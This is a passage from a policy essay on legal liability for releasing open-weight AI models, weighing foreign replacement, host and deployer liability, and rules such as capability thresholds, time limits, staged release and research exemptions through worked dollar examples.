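The gap between Chinese open-weight models and American hosted ones depends on the task and which models are compared. Two Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, but that result doesn't measure the gap with the strongest hosted models. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that open-source Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

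#### What victims could collect

An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay only if it has jurisdiction over the company, and victims can collect only from assets they can reach. Alibaba sells cloud services abroad and has shares traded in New York, so victims might be able to collect from it. A laboratory that only posts files online could ignore the lawsuit. The victims would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the American judgment, and it might refuse.

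European victims would have the same difficulty with the developer, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets them claim from the importer of a defective product. A company that commercially supplies a Chinese model in Europe might count as an importer. Someone who downloads the model for private use probably would not.

Victims might seek compensation from the companies that run the model. The Manhattan Institute explains that Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers. These hosts can monitor requests and close accounts, and the largest could pay for a very large loss. But the ARCH Act would exempt hosts and deployers, so victims who could not recover damages from the foreign developer would have to rely on other laws, such as negligence.

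The AI LEAD Act would instead make a deployer liable in that situation. The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys an open-source model always be liable. Several US senators want to hold both makers and users liable when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Suppose the original developer in the example is Chinese and victims cannot collect from it. The fine-tuner and agent builder still have only $55 million to cover $2 billion of damage. If the altered model ran on a large American host's computers, and the law made the host liable, the victims could collect in full. If the attacker ran the model privately, there would be no host to sue. Host liability would make hosts more careful about their customers, but some of the most dangerous users would avoid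 using a host.

#### Whether foreign models would replace American ones

If American developers stopped publishing weights, many users would switch to Chinese models. Suppose 90% of the benefits to others and 90% of the expected harm moved to a Chinese model. Withholding the American model would prevent only $2 million of expected harm, and would cost the developer $15 million and other people $10 million. Victims of the Chinese model might also have no developer to collect from.

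When the release is worth only $2 million to others, replacement by a foreign model can make withholding the wrong choice. Withholding would prevent $2 million of harm but cost $15.2 million. On these figures, withholding is right only if less than about 17% of the benefits and harm moves to the foreign model. This assumes that the developer's $15 million is a real gain to society and not just business taken from competitors.

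A replacement could also be less safe. The Manhattan Institute cites tests that found Chinese models far easier than American ones to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) or hijack. The difference matters most for ordinary users and careless modifiers, since a determined attacker can usually remove the refusals from either kind of model.

But users can switch only if a comparable foreign model exists. If an American release would be the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, withholding it could give defenders time to prepare, which on Clark's estimate might be up to a year and a half for advanced hacking. Liability could do much more good then than when the model only matches what Chinese laboratories have already published.

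Deployer liability could also keep some businesses, though not criminals, from switching to foreign models. A company would have a reason to prefer an American model if it could be liable in place of an unreachable foreign developer.

### Narrower rules for open releases

Legislators could try to discourage dangerous releases without discouraging useful ones. The table applies several rules to the example, on the assumption that the $20 million of expected harm is spread evenly over the five years after release and that courts judge negligence correctly. Releasing the model in stages is assumed to cut the expected harm to $12 million, cost the developer $1 million, and reduce other people's benefit by 5%.

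| Rule | Developer's expected liability | If other people gain $100 million | If other people gain $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for five years | $20 million | Withholds, wrongly | Withholds, rightly |
| Strict liability for two years | $8 million | Publishes, rightly | Publishes, wrongly |
| Strict liability only above a capability threshold that the model does not reach | $0 | Publishes, rightly | Publishes, wrongly |
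| Strict liability for five years, with a staged release | $12 million | Publishes, rightly | Publishes, rightly |
| Negligence | $0 if publishing was reasonable, about $19 million if not | Publishes, rightly | Withholds, rightly |

Negligence leads to the right decision in both cases, but only because the table assumes courts make no mistakes. If victims could prove carelessness only one time in five, the developer would expect to pay about $3.9 million for the harmful release and would go ahead with it.

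#### A capability threshold

A capability threshold would leave most open-weight models under ordinary law and apply strict liability only to the most dangerous ones. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove.

Ramakrishnan doubts that lawmakers could draw the line clearly. A model that can attack a power grid on its own would probably be above it. A model that finds flaws in complex software is harder to classify, as is one that finds flaws only in simple software. These models differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a court applying negligence would consider anyway.

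Any threshold would also need regular updates. Once many open models can do the same dangerous thing, making a developer withhold one more such model adds little safety. As of July 2026, the founder of Drupal had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier, but expected that one eventually would. A regulator that keeps a list of specific dangerous abilities and tests models for them would probably handle these changes better than a statute with a fixed definition.

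#### A time limit

The ARCH Act's clause on released weights covers harm within five years. In the example, any time limit shorter than three years and nine months would make the release profitable for the developer, whether or not it was good for society.

The best reason for a time limit on developer liability is that an old model usually adds less danger once better ones are available. But people may discover new ways to use an old model, so its risk does not necessarily fall every year. Liability could instead end when comparable models become widely available. This would follow the risk more closely, but courts would have to decide which models were comparable.

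#### Staged and structured release

In a staged release like Z.AI's, a developer could let power companies and banks test a model for several months before publishing the weights. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Those repairs would still help after publication, even if someone later removed the model's refusals.

Strict liability gives the developer a reason to stage the release. In the example, doing so turns an expected loss of $5 million into an expected profit of $2 million. But if the early testers found nothing useful, the delay would cost money without reducing the harm.

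Structured release gives people different levels of access, and the differences may be permanent. Trusted researchers might receive the weights while everyone else uses a hosted version. This preserves much of the research benefit and lets the developer monitor ordinary users, but most customers would still depend on the developer, and someone could steal or leak a researcher's copy.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to encourage open releases. Leading laboratories would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The trade would not protect them from victims' lawsuits, so a strictly liable laboratory would still expect to lose $5 million on the release in the example, and would accept only if cooperation was worth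 more than that loss. Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group, discussed a certification and testing safe harbor for open models, which would address liability directly but need reliable tests.

#### Research exemptions

Legislators could also exempt research, so that universities and independent experts could examine dangerous models without risking enormous damages. But if the exemption also covered publishing the weights, criminals could download a university's model as easily as a company's. A better exemption would protect people who test a model and report what they find, but not people who publish the weights of models with the most dangerous abilities. The EU's exclusion for open-source software depends instead on whether the supplier is acting commercially, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.
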